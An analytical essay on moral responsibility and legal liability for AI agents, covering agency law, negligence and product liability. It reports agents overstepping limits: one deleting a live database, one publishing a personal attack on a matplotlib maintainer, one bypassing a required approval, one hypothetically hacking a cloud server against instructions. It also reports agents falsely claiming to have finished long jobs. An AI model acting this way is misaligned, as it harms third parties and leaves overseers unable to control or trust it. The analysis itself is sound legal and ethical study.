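People at Railway could have predicted that someone or something would eventually delete the wrong data, because they had already guarded against it on the dashboard. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would respond to a login problem by deleting a database, but a token limited to the test environment would probably have prevented the deletion. A delay, which Railway has since added, would have made it easy to reverse.

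Each side mainly blamed someone else. Crane called the incident a failure by Cursor and Railway, while Railway's chief executive described a "rogue customer AI" with a token that gave it full permission. The Daily WTF's *empty pockets*, a commentary on the case, criticised the powerful tokens but also questioned why PocketOS had stored one with its code. The case is a problem of many hands, but there is no responsibility gap, because people at several companies made choices whose risks they could have recognised.

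### An agent attacks a software maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word personal attack on its blog. Shambaugh's account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, includes a statement from the agent's operator, who came forward anonymously later that month.

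The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to find and fix faults, manage its own schedule and blog often. When it reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Its personality file described it as a programming "God" and contained the instruction "Don't stand down", although the agent could edit this file and may have added some of the lines itself. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, as The Decoder also reports.

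Nobody outside can confirm whether the agent wrote the attack post without instruction or approval. Shambaugh puts the chance that it did at 75%, the chance that the operator directed or approved the post at 20%, and the chance that a human was pretending to be an agent at 5%. Records of the account's public activity support the first possibility, because they show 59 hours of continuous work, day and night, with the post published eight hours in.

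A person bears some responsibility in all three cases. Even if the operator's account is true, the operator let an agent with a combative personality publish whatever it produced and told it not to ask first. The operator could have known that it might attack someone, though not that it would attack Shambaugh. Not having read the post is a poor excuse, because the operator had chosen not to read the agent's posts before they appeared.

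Lack of foresight cannot excuse what happened next either. After the agent reported criticism of the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. The agent ran for six days after the post appeared. The companies whose models it used had much less chance to notice anything, because the operator switched between several companies' models and no company could see everything the agent was doing.

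The operator therefore seems morally responsible but is not accountable, because nobody can make an anonymous person explain themselves or face consequences.

The same affair also included a case where accountability worked. A reporter at the news site Ars Technica used AI while covering the story, and the article contained invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and the site issued a public statement. The Shamblog points out that readers knew whom to be unhappy with and could put pressure on the site to win back their trust. This is the kind of vulnerability Vallor and Vierkant have in mind, and Rathbun's operator avoided it by staying anonymous.

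### Could the agent answer for itself?

Both agents produced something like an apology. Rathbun published one on its blog, and the PocketOS agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given," when Crane asked why it had deleted the data. If an agent can explain what it did wrong and express regret, perhaps it can be accountable too.

Some philosophers would treat AI systems themselves as responsible, at least to some extent. Vallor and Vierkant discuss Gogoshin's argument that a machine can be a responsible agent if it reliably follows moral norms, whether or not it feels anything. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions List's proposal to treat AI systems as responsible in the way that organisations are. Organisations have no feelings of their own either, but they contain people who understand moral reasons and can act on them.

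In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) ask which duties it would be useful to give an AI agent, leaving aside what the agent really is. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running years after its owner has died. If it then harmed someone, a court could seize its money or shut it down. Proposals to give agents a legal identity rest on similar reasoning.

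Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also thinks that responsibility can extend to agents when it is impractical to trace their decisions to a particular human. But Burgess still holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible for it.

There are reasons to doubt that an agent can be morally responsible for what it does, even when it apologises. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is hard to verify, so the PocketOS agent's confession may not describe what caused the deletion, and nothing shows that the agent felt regret. Developers can train a model to behave better, but Vallor and Vierkant argue that it takes people who understand moral reasons to do this, and that the training does not give the model that understanding. It is also unclear what it would mean to punish an agent that, as The Shamblog observes, anyone can edit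 or copy endlessly.

Most of these objections do not defeat the practical proposal, because it does not require the agent to feel remorse. Seizing an ownerless agent's money could compensate its victims even if the agent understood nothing. But PocketOS was a known company, and Rathbun had a living operator who could have stopped it. Holding either agent responsible would mainly have given the people involved an excuse.

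### Who deserves blame for the invoices

Nobody in the invoice example knew that the agent had stopped early, but whoever decided to let it pay bills overnight without any check is the most obvious candidate for blame. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew or could easily have found out. By late 2026, published tests had shown that agents often claim to have finished long, repetitive jobs when they have not. The owner of a small company might reasonably have missed those tests, but the system provider had less excuse. If the provider knew about the problem and sold the agent as reliable anyway, it deserves a large share of the blame. So does the model developer if it knew and failed to warn the provider.

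The office manager could easily become a moral crumple zone, because no one else received the report. If the manager's job was to read it each morning and nobody had provided a list of unopened invoices, the manager deserves little or no blame. The manager would deserve more blame if he or she had set up the agent, or had noticed wrong totals before and said nothing.

Now suppose the company had taken sensible precautions, holding large payments for approval and comparing a sample of invoices with the log every morning, but one small duplicate payment still got through. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame. Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, argues that someone should fill such a gap only if, among other conditions, the harm is more than trivial and there is no other way to achieve the same good. A small duplicate payment that the supplier refunds would probably not meet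 those conditions.

Even if the money was lost for good, the owner could still take responsibility by explaining the loss to the accountant and changing how the agent works. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* calls taking responsibility this way "responsibilization". The owner is better suited to this than the office manager because the owner can change the arrangement and has chosen to accept the burden. If the owner instead ordered the manager to accept it, the manager would again be a crumple zone.

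## When an agent's statements and transactions bind the person it acts for

Whether the company owes the second supplier $900 depends on attribution, the legal step by which an act counts as someone's own, and not on who deserves blame. Every company relies on attribution, because a company can make contracts only through others. When an office buyer orders paper, the law treats the order as the company's. Courts now have to decide when to treat what an AI agent writes or does the same way.

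Deciding whether an agent's act binds the person it acts for is fairly easy when the agent follows its instructions. IMDA's working group thought that courts could then "look through" the software to the person who gave the instructions. If the agent departs from its instructions, or carries them out in an unexpected way, there may be no human intention behind the act.

### Actual and apparent authority

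The law has long dealt with a similar problem for people. A legal agent can commit the person they act for (the principal) if the agent has authority to do so.

Actual authority comes from what the principal has communicated to the legal agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user's command or permission setting might give a software agent express authority, and that a habit of letting it do certain tasks without stepping in might give it implied authority.

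Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. Suppose a company introduces someone to suppliers as its buyer but privately forbids the buyer to spend more than $5,000. A supplier who reasonably believes that the buyer can place a $10,000 order can usually hold the company to that order. The supplier's belief has to rest on something the company said or did, so the buyer's own assurances are not enough.

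A principal can also accept an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will*, a guide for companies by the law firm Venable, explains that the principal must know the material facts when accepting the deal or its benefits.

An AI agent cannot be a legal agent in the full sense, because it is not a person and cannot consent to act for someone else. If a person buying for a company exceeds their authority, the company or the supplier may be able to sue that person. Software cannot be sued, so when it exceeds its authority, the loss has to fall on the company, the supplier or another firm.

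Courts could instead treat the AI agent as an instrument, like a fax machine, so that whatever it sends counts as its user's own message. Or they could apply the rules of authority by analogy. The choice would matter if the invoice agent had agreed to a late fee of $90,000. If the agent were an instrument, the company would have made the promise and would need other grounds for not paying, such as proving a mistake. Under the rules of authority, the supplier would first have to show that the company had allowed the agent to make such a promise or had led the supplier to believe it could. According to Venable, US courts have not yet settled whether a company answers for an AI agent that acts outside its limits.

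### The American rule on "electronic agents"

In the United States, a company cannot escape a contract merely because software made it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that start or respond to transactions "without review or action by an individual at the time". The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this definition is broad enough to include modern AI agents.

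Under the Act, a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". This removes the objection that no human was involved. The Act does not define when an action is legally attributable, so courts must decide whether the agent's action was that person's.

The same problem arises when an agent clicks "I agree" on a website. Venable warns that a company may have to follow terms its agent accepted, even though no employee saw them. Frankfurt Kurnit considers it unsettled whether a consumer has received notice of such terms and given informed consent when an agent clicks through them.

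### A chatbot's false statement

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) concerned a statement rather than a transaction. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that they could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow this. It argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements.

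The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, the tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it appears on an ordinary page or comes from a chatbot.

The decision is useful mainly against companies that try to blame their software. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. The customer won because the airline had been careless about its chatbot's accuracy, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. The airline had also put the chatbot on its own website to answer customers' questions, which makes the case easier than one where an agent emails a supplier without being asked.

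### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whether Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, could get out of trades that two programs had made. Quoine had failed to update some security credentials, so its system lost access to outside market prices. A program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate.

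Quoine argued that it could reverse the trades under the rule of unilateral mistake. This rule can release a mistaken party from a contract if the other party knew about the mistake when they made the contract. But no human at B2C2 was following the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. IMDA reports that the majority looked at what the programmer of B2C2's software knew when writing it. The programmer had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood.

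The dissenting judge asked instead whether a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have recognised a serious error. If so, in the judge's view, "the unknown activities of two computers in the middle of the night" should not bind the parties.

Both programs in the case were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The majority's approach is hard to apply to an AI agent, which may make choices its builders never considered. It is also unclear who would count as the programmer. The model developer's engineers trained the model without knowing anything about a particular supplier, while the office manager gave the agent its task but wrote no code. If a court looked only at what the engineers knew, it would almost never find that anyone knew of a mistake, and the other side could keep even an absurd windfall.

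The dissenting approach avoids that result but makes contracts less certain, because a company could not be sure of a bargain until a court decided what was commercially reasonable. It seems better suited to gross errors than to ordinary bad deals. A supplier who receives an unexplained promise of $90,000 should suspect a mistake, but a promise of $900 might be normal.

### Can a software vendor be the employer's legal agent?

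The rules of authority usually help outsiders hold a company responsible for software it used. In *Mobley v Workday*, however, job applicants are trying to use agency law to hold the software's supplier responsible.

Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's tools for screening job applicants discriminated on the basis of race, age and disability. Federal law bans discrimination by employers and their agents. In July 2024, the federal court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2024). According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, the court reasoned that employers cannot escape liability by delegating traditional functions such as hiring to someone else. Mobley had alleged that the software did more than apply employers' criteria by rote, because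 it recommended some candidates and rejected others, according to the National Law Review.

As Maynard Nexsen, another law firm, explains, the surviving theory was that Workday itself was the employer's agent, although some summaries describe its tools that way. Workday is a company and can be a legal agent in the ordinary sense, so the ruling does not treat software as one. It does suggest that a vendor may be held responsible for decisions its customers delegate to its product.

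The case has continued to go mostly against Workday. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. On 22 June 2026, it refused to dismiss claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the connection to California was that Workday allegedly designed and operated the tools there. On 6 July, the judge also refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims, according to Law360's case record, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

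These rulings decide which claims can proceed, not whether the tools discriminated. They also concern laws that specifically mention employers' agents. A supplier who wants $900 could not use these rulings to claim the money from the system provider.

### Whether an agent has its user's permission

A user may be free to shop on a website whose owner does not want AI agents there. Judge Milan Smith considered such a case for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for a logged-in user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its website, and sued under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised access to computers.

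In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. The judge thought Perplexity probably had the users' permission but not Amazon's, and needed both.

The Ninth Circuit reversed this on 4 August. It held that, on the evidence so far, Perplexity was probably not accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The user gained access with the help of the assistant, which the court called "a tool, not a person". The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

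The court found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whether Perplexity had permission. The ruling therefore does not establish that an agent inherits its user's permission. It also left open claims for other kinds of wrong, and the possibility that Perplexity controls the assistant enough to be the one gaining access. Perplexity had argued that the assistant had no intent apart from what the user told it to do. That argument would be less convincing if the assistant had bought something the user never asked for.

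Treating the assistant as the user's tool also has a disadvantage for users. The court noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, so a customer who uses an AI agent where those terms forbid it may be breaking a contract.

Amazon has since turned to that approach. The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 September, and Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026), updated in late November, says the case is returning to the district court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about what its servers did. Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, and told customers that using an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had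 accepted. If Amazon proves its accusation about the servers, the facts behind the August ruling could change.

### Does a company know what its logs show?

All these disputes are about whether an act or statement counts as the company's. Sometimes the legal outcome also depends on what the company knew. In the invoice example, no employee had read the log, which leaves open whether the company knew about the 50 unopened invoices.

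The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees and other legal agents learn about matters within their jobs. If the clerk who deals with suppliers learns that one has gone bankrupt, the law usually treats the company as knowing it too, even if the clerk tells nobody.

Whose knowledge counts as a company's can depend on the purpose of the law. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), an investment manager used company money to buy a large stake in a New Zealand business without the board's knowledge. The company had a duty to disclose the stake once it knew of the purchase. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, held that the manager's knowledge was enough. Otherwise, a board could avoid the duty by paying as little attention as possible to its investment managers.

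Courts disagree about whether to combine what different people know. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court allowed a jury to combine what several employees knew when the bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals. But in *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), England's Court of Appeal would not combine a seller's knowledge with his agent's statement to find fraud when the agent had made the statement innocently and only the seller knew it was false.

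These rules all depend on a person knowing something, and in the invoice example no person did. No court seems to have decided whether a company knows what is in an execution log that nobody has read, or whether an AI agent can "know" something on the company's behalf.

The best argument that the company did know is a comparison with a human clerk. A clerk who skipped 50 invoices would have known, and a court might well have attributed that knowledge to the company. If replacing the clerk with software means the company knows less, the company has a reason to delegate more and check the work less, which is the problem the Privy Council wanted to avoid.

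On the other hand, a log may contain thousands of entries. Treating a company as aware of every one would make "knowledge" mean little more than having the data, and could discourage companies from keeping detailed logs. A sensible compromise would be to say that nobody at the company actually knew about the 50 invoices, but ask whether someone should have looked. Many laws treat a person who ought to have known something much like one who did.

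In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about risk. They say that deployers know or ought to know that agents can cause harm by exceeding their instructions, because such incidents have been reported. They also say that directors should find out about agents their staff use without approval. The same group is proposing a registration system for agents, which would be more attractive if courts accepted these arguments. Even if they are right, a deployer who knows that agents sometimes misreport their work does not necessarily know that a particular report is false.

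### Passing a false report to a customer

The distinction matters when a company sends a false report to someone outside it. Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs the invoice agent for a client and forwards the agent's false message, "All 240 invoices checked and reconciled." After *Moffatt*, the firm would have trouble arguing that the statement was the agent's and not its own. If the firm had promised to check every invoice, it would also have broken its contract, even if it didn't know the message was false.

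But the client may have further claims that depend on the firm's state of mind. Under the classic English test from *Derry v Peek* (1889), a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. Applied to the forwarded report, the general rules would probably work as follows:

| What people at the firm knew | Likely position |
|---|---|
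| Nobody had read the log or had any reason to doubt the report | An innocent false statement. The client may be able to cancel a contract that the report persuaded it to sign, such as a renewal. |
| Earlier checks had found false reports, but nobody compared this one with the log | The firm ought to have checked, which supports a claim for negligence. |
| A manager suspected that the report was false and chose not to look | A court may treat this as not caring whether the report was true, and so as fraud. |
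| The person who forwarded the report had read the log and understood it | The firm knew the statement was false, and a claim for fraud would be strong. |

If one employee had read the log and another had innocently forwarded the report, the result might depend on whether the court would combine their knowledge.

Choosing not to read the log is therefore poor protection. Venable warns, in the context of patents, that an agent's records may later support an accusation of wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one suspects. A firm that learns that a report it sent was false should correct it promptly, because it can no longer plead ignorance.

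### Whether the company owes the $900

The supplier needs the agent's email only if the company did not already owe the fee. If the original contract set a $900 charge for late payment and the company paid late, it owes the fee whatever the agent wrote. If the contract had no such term, the company owes the fee only if the email created an obligation to pay it. In common-law countries, a new promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return, such as more time to pay, though there are exceptions.

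If the email could create a contract, the E-SIGN Act prevents an American company from rejecting the contract just because software wrote the email. The supplier would still have to show that the promise was attributable to the company.

The company had told the agent to match invoices with payments, which does not obviously include negotiating fees. The agent's access to the company's email would not prove that it had permission to agree to charges. The supplier would have a better case for actual authority if the agent had often agreed to small fees and the company had knowingly allowed it.

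Apparent authority may be the supplier's best argument. It would be fairly strong if the company had told suppliers to settle billing questions with that email address and had honoured the agent's earlier promises. It would be much weaker if this was the agent's first message to the supplier, or if the company had warned suppliers that only a named employee could approve extra charges. The amount matters too, because $900 is easier to accept as routine than $90,000.

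The office manager did not ratify the promise by reading the work report, because the report did not mention it. Paying the fee after reading the email would probably ratify it. If the payment went out unnoticed in a batch, the company could argue that nobody knew the material facts. Once the manager finds the email, the company should either accept the fee or object promptly, since a long silence could look like acceptance.

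IMDA suggests using contract terms to avoid such disputes. A company that reviews its agent's purchases weekly could include a right to cancel them within a week. A similar term for late fees would have given the manager time to find the email, although a small company may struggle to get a large supplier to agree to one.

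## Who must pay when an agent's work causes loss

The $900 fee is small compared with the $18,000 bill the company paid twice. The supplier owes the second payment back, because people normally have to return money they receive by mistake. But the supplier is bankrupt, so the company can only join the other creditors and will probably get little or nothing. To recover its loss, the company has to show that someone else is liable. It might rely on a contract, on negligence (carelessness that causes harm), or on product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if nobody was careless.

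Who must pay usually depends first on the contracts between the parties. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the taskforce's draft statement on AI said it expected the chain of contracts between suppliers and users to govern many commercial disputes, so negligence cases might be rare. Negligence matters most when the contract does not cover the problem, or when the injured party had no contract with whoever caused it.

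### What a negligence claim must prove

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their loss, and that the loss was not too remote. A company cannot sue itself, so these elements are easier to illustrate with a bookkeeping firm that runs the invoice agent for a client, where the client loses the $18,000.

The firm almost certainly owes its client a duty of care, because it took on the client's accounts and knew that the client would rely on it. A claim against the model developer would be much harder. CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that under English law, someone who has lost only money generally needs a "special relationship" with the defendant, in which the defendant assumed responsibility towards them. A developer that has never heard of the client is unlikely to have assumed responsibility for the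 client's invoices.

To prove a breach, the client has to show that the firm took less care than a reasonable firm would have. This can be harder with an agent than with a clerk. If a clerk had carelessly skipped 50 invoices, the firm would have been liable even if it had hired, trained and supervised the clerk well, because employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work. According to the UKJT's final statement, summarised in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), nobody has this "vicarious" liability for AI. The client would therefore need to find a careless human decision, such as letting the agent pay bills with no check. A firm that replaces a clerk with an agent might owe less for the same mistake, unless it promised in its contract to check every invoice.

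Causation depends on what would have happened if the firm had been careful. Comparing the log with the invoice list the next morning would probably have been too late to stop the payment. Comparing them before payment would have shown the 50 unopened invoices, but someone would still have had to open the right one and recognise the duplicate.

The log makes this case fairly easy to prove, because the client does not need to know why the agent stopped at 190. In other cases, the cause could be the user's instructions, the provider's software or the model's training. Some members of IMDA's working group thought a claimant might find it nearly impossible to tell which. Others replied that courts have always had to deal with poor evidence and complicated facts. English courts sometimes relax the test when nobody can prove how a loss arose, as Mills & Reeve discuss in connection with AI. Courts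 may ask whether the defendant materially increased the risk, but they have used this approach mainly for industrial diseases and might not extend it to a lost payment.

### A $2 check against an $18,000 loss

American courts sometimes explain the standard of care with a formula from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

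B < P × L

Suppose it costs $2 a night to compare the log with the invoice list before any payment goes out, and that a firm without this check has a 1-in-200 chance each night of losing $18,000. The expected loss is $90 a night, so a firm that leaves out the check is negligent. It would be negligent even if the check prevented only one in ten of these losses, because that would still save an average of $9 a night.

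Once the unopened invoices are found, someone has to check them. If the agent left 50 unopened every night, and a person paid $25 an hour spent two minutes on each, the total cost would be about $44, which is still less than $90. Checking all 240 at the same rate would cost $200, so the formula would not require it.

The case against the system provider can be even stronger under the formula. If building the comparison into the product cost $50,000, and 1,000 customers used it every night for a year, that would be about 14 cents per customer per night.

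In practice, nobody knows P this precisely. The tests of overclaiming show that agents often skip files in long jobs, but they don't measure how often a skipped invoice is an expensive duplicate. Courts therefore tend to rely on evidence such as industry practice, published guidance and earlier incidents. IMDA's group agreed that a party with inadequate safeguards for what it controls would fall short of the standard, but found it hard to say what level of safeguards was reasonable. The invented figures still show why a court might expect a cheap automatic check without expecting anyone to redo the agent's work.

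### Foreseeing the harm but not how it happens

A defendant is normally liable in negligence only for types of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, but does not need to have foreseen how the harm would come about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy took a lamp to the hole, where it fell in and exploded, burning him badly. The boy won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

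IMDA's paper applies the same reasoning to a trading agent that causes losses by stealing from other users' accounts. Its deployer might never have imagined the theft, but could easily have foreseen that a trading agent might cause financial loss. Likewise, a bookkeeping firm that lets an agent pay bills can foresee wrong payments without predicting that the agent will stop at the 190th invoice.

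The type of harm is not always easy to separate from the manner in which it happens. In *Doughty v Turner*, decided a year after *Hughes*, an asbestos cement cover slid into a vat of very hot liquid. Nobody knew that the heat would make the cover react chemically, and the vat erupted and burned a worker. England's Court of Appeal held that a splash was foreseeable but that the eruption was a different kind of accident, so the worker lost. A lawyer can more easily argue that a loss was foreseeable by describing it broadly, as "financial loss", than narrowly, as "loss from an agent breaking into a server".

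Some of IMDA's members went further. They argued that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen that it may do something unexpected and has accepted that risk. They added that giving an agent more freedom is also a choice. As an example, they discussed an agent that was supposed to get the head of engineering's approval before changing a live product. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way round the requirement.

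Taken literally, this argument would make almost every harm foreseeable, so remoteness would barely limit liability. The group recognised that foreseeability would remain a problem unless courts could identify a particular type of harm. The argument is more convincing when the known behaviour is specific, such as agents' tendency to overclaim on long, repetitive jobs. A warning that "agents may act unexpectedly" is much less useful, because nobody can work out from it which precaution to take.

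### California rules out one defence

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code to stop defendants from blaming the AI itself. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the person suing. Such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

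Under the section, a defendant can still present evidence about causation or foreseeability, or argue that another person or organisation was partly at fault. An April 2025 version of the bill did not list these exceptions, and TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that it risked imposing strict liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 316* (2025), its analysis of that version, that the bill did not change the basis for liability. According to the committee, the bill only removed a defence that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably have failed.

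AB 316 may therefore change the wording of some defences more than the outcome of many cases. In California, the invoice agent's provider could not defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to stop. It could still argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the agent stopping, or that the company should have checked the log. The argument about foreseeability is close to the defence that the law forbids, and courts will have to work out how the two differ.

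### Liability for defective products

Under strict product liability, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its manufacturer was careless. Whether software counts as a product varies by jurisdiction. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that in England, software on its own is unlikely to count as "goods", so strict liability mainly concerns AI inside physical products.

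The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly includes software. It covers products that reach the EU market or enter service there after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the previous rules from 1985. Its introductory recitals state that software delivered over the internet is included and that an AI provider is a manufacturer. A model developer could also be liable if its model was a component that made the finished agent defective. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a business.

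Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to its recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Listing every possible side effect does not make an unsafe product safe, and a contract cannot take away an injured person's rights under the directive.

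The directive also makes these cases easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Defendants can challenge these presumptions. They can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries may limit this defence.

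These rights belong only to natural persons, which excludes companies, and they cover only some kinds of loss:

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a person's belongings, even if they also use them for work | Yes, except the defective product itself |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
| Loss of private data, such as family photographs | Yes, but there may be nothing to compensate if a free backup exists |
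| Loss of data used for work, even partly | No |
| Money lost without any of the covered kinds of damage | No |

Someone whose agent permanently deletes their family photographs may therefore have a claim under the directive, but PocketOS, the company whose live database a coding agent deleted, would not. Neither would the company in the invoice example, because it is not a natural person and lost only money. That company might also struggle to show a defect, since the directive covers a product's safety, not how well it does its job. The directive does not affect claims under contract law or national negligence law.

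American courts often reach a similar result through the economic loss rule. A buyer whose product fails and causes only financial loss can generally sue only under the contract, not for negligence or strict product liability. In *East River Steamship Corp v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines on four oil tankers damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court refused to let the companies that had chartered the ships recover repair costs and lost income under product liability, because it thought businesses could bargain over that risk when they bought the goods.

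Courts also limit claims by outsiders who have lost only money, partly because financial losses can spread widely. After a gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). The rule varies by state and has exceptions, including for fraud and some professional advice. But most losses an agent can cause in office work are financial, so the rule may protect providers more often than any argument that AI is unpredictable.

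### An assistant that hacks a server

IMDA's working group tested fault-based and strict liability on a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent sold by Company Y. Y's terms state that users remain responsible for the agent's actions and that it may do unexpected things. Alice has told the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. It has to sign her up for a popular class at midnight, using her details from a document stored with a cloud company, Z, but Z's service is down for maintenance.

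The agent hacks into Z's servers, which causes further downtime and exposes other customers' documents. Some of those customers become victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent acknowledges that this is a high-impact action, but says that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up. Z and the identity theft victims want compensation.

Each claimant would face several difficulties in negligence. The group thought all the companies could foresee that their carelessness might harm outsiders. But Y had no close relationship with Z or its customers, and if Y owed them a duty of care, it might owe one to everyone. One answer was that a wider duty might be fair, because companies that release agents on a large scale intend them to affect many people.

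To decide who had breached a duty, the group looked at what each party could control. The model developer could train its model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, while Y could test the whole product and give people ways to supervise it. The company that supplied the browser tool was harder to blame, because the tool worked correctly. Some members suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". She had told the agent to ask first, and watching it constantly would defeat the purpose of having it. Z had taken standard security measures, but the group wondered whether companies like Z should in future guard specifically against agents.

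Even if someone had been careless, Z would have to prove that the carelessness caused the hack. The agent's written reasoning suggests that it registered Alice's instruction and ignored it, but this may not be what caused its behaviour. A court might also decide that hacking was too remote a result of using an assistant for everyday errands. The group concluded that the hack could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. In that case, Z and its customers would bear their own losses.

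Strict liability would avoid much of this. The group considered letting victims claim from any of a defined set of parties, such as the developer, the provider and the deployer, who would then divide the cost among themselves. Dividing it could take years of argument over technical evidence, so one party might have to pay first and recover from the others later. Deciding who should be in the set and who should pay first would be difficult.

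Members disagreed about whether agents were dangerous enough to justify strict liability. Some compared them to the reservoir in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), which burst and flooded a neighbouring mine. That case led to a rule that landowners can be liable without fault for dangerous things that escape from their land. Others were wary of treating agents as dangerous in that sense. Possible compromises included restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only victims one or two steps away from the agent. Most members thought existing law could deal with many cases, though claimants would find it expensive and difficult to use. The group included academics, lawyers in private practice, and staff of OpenAI, Meta and Google who took part as individuals.

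### How contracts pass the risk to customers

Y's terms are a disclaimer, an attempt to avoid liability by warning the other party or making it accept the risk. IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain could do the same, leaving the user with all the risk. A small business or consumer usually has to accept the provider's standard terms or go without the product. The group thought there might need to be a limit on how far a company could escape liability by warning that something might go wrong.

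Many software contracts also cap what the provider must pay. Suppose the invoice company pays $100 a month for its agent, and the contract limits the provider's liability to twelve months' fees. The company could then recover at most $1,200 of its $18,000 loss under the contract. The contract might also exclude certain kinds of loss.

Courts generally enforce such terms between businesses, within limits. In England and Singapore, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 can prevent a company from relying on an unreasonable exclusion in its standard terms. American courts may refuse to apply a cap to fraud or, in many states, to gross negligence. If a provider advertised that its agent "checks every invoice" while knowing that it often did not, such a clause might not protect it. IMDA's group also warned developers not to overstate an agent's reliability and then rely on a broad disclaimer.

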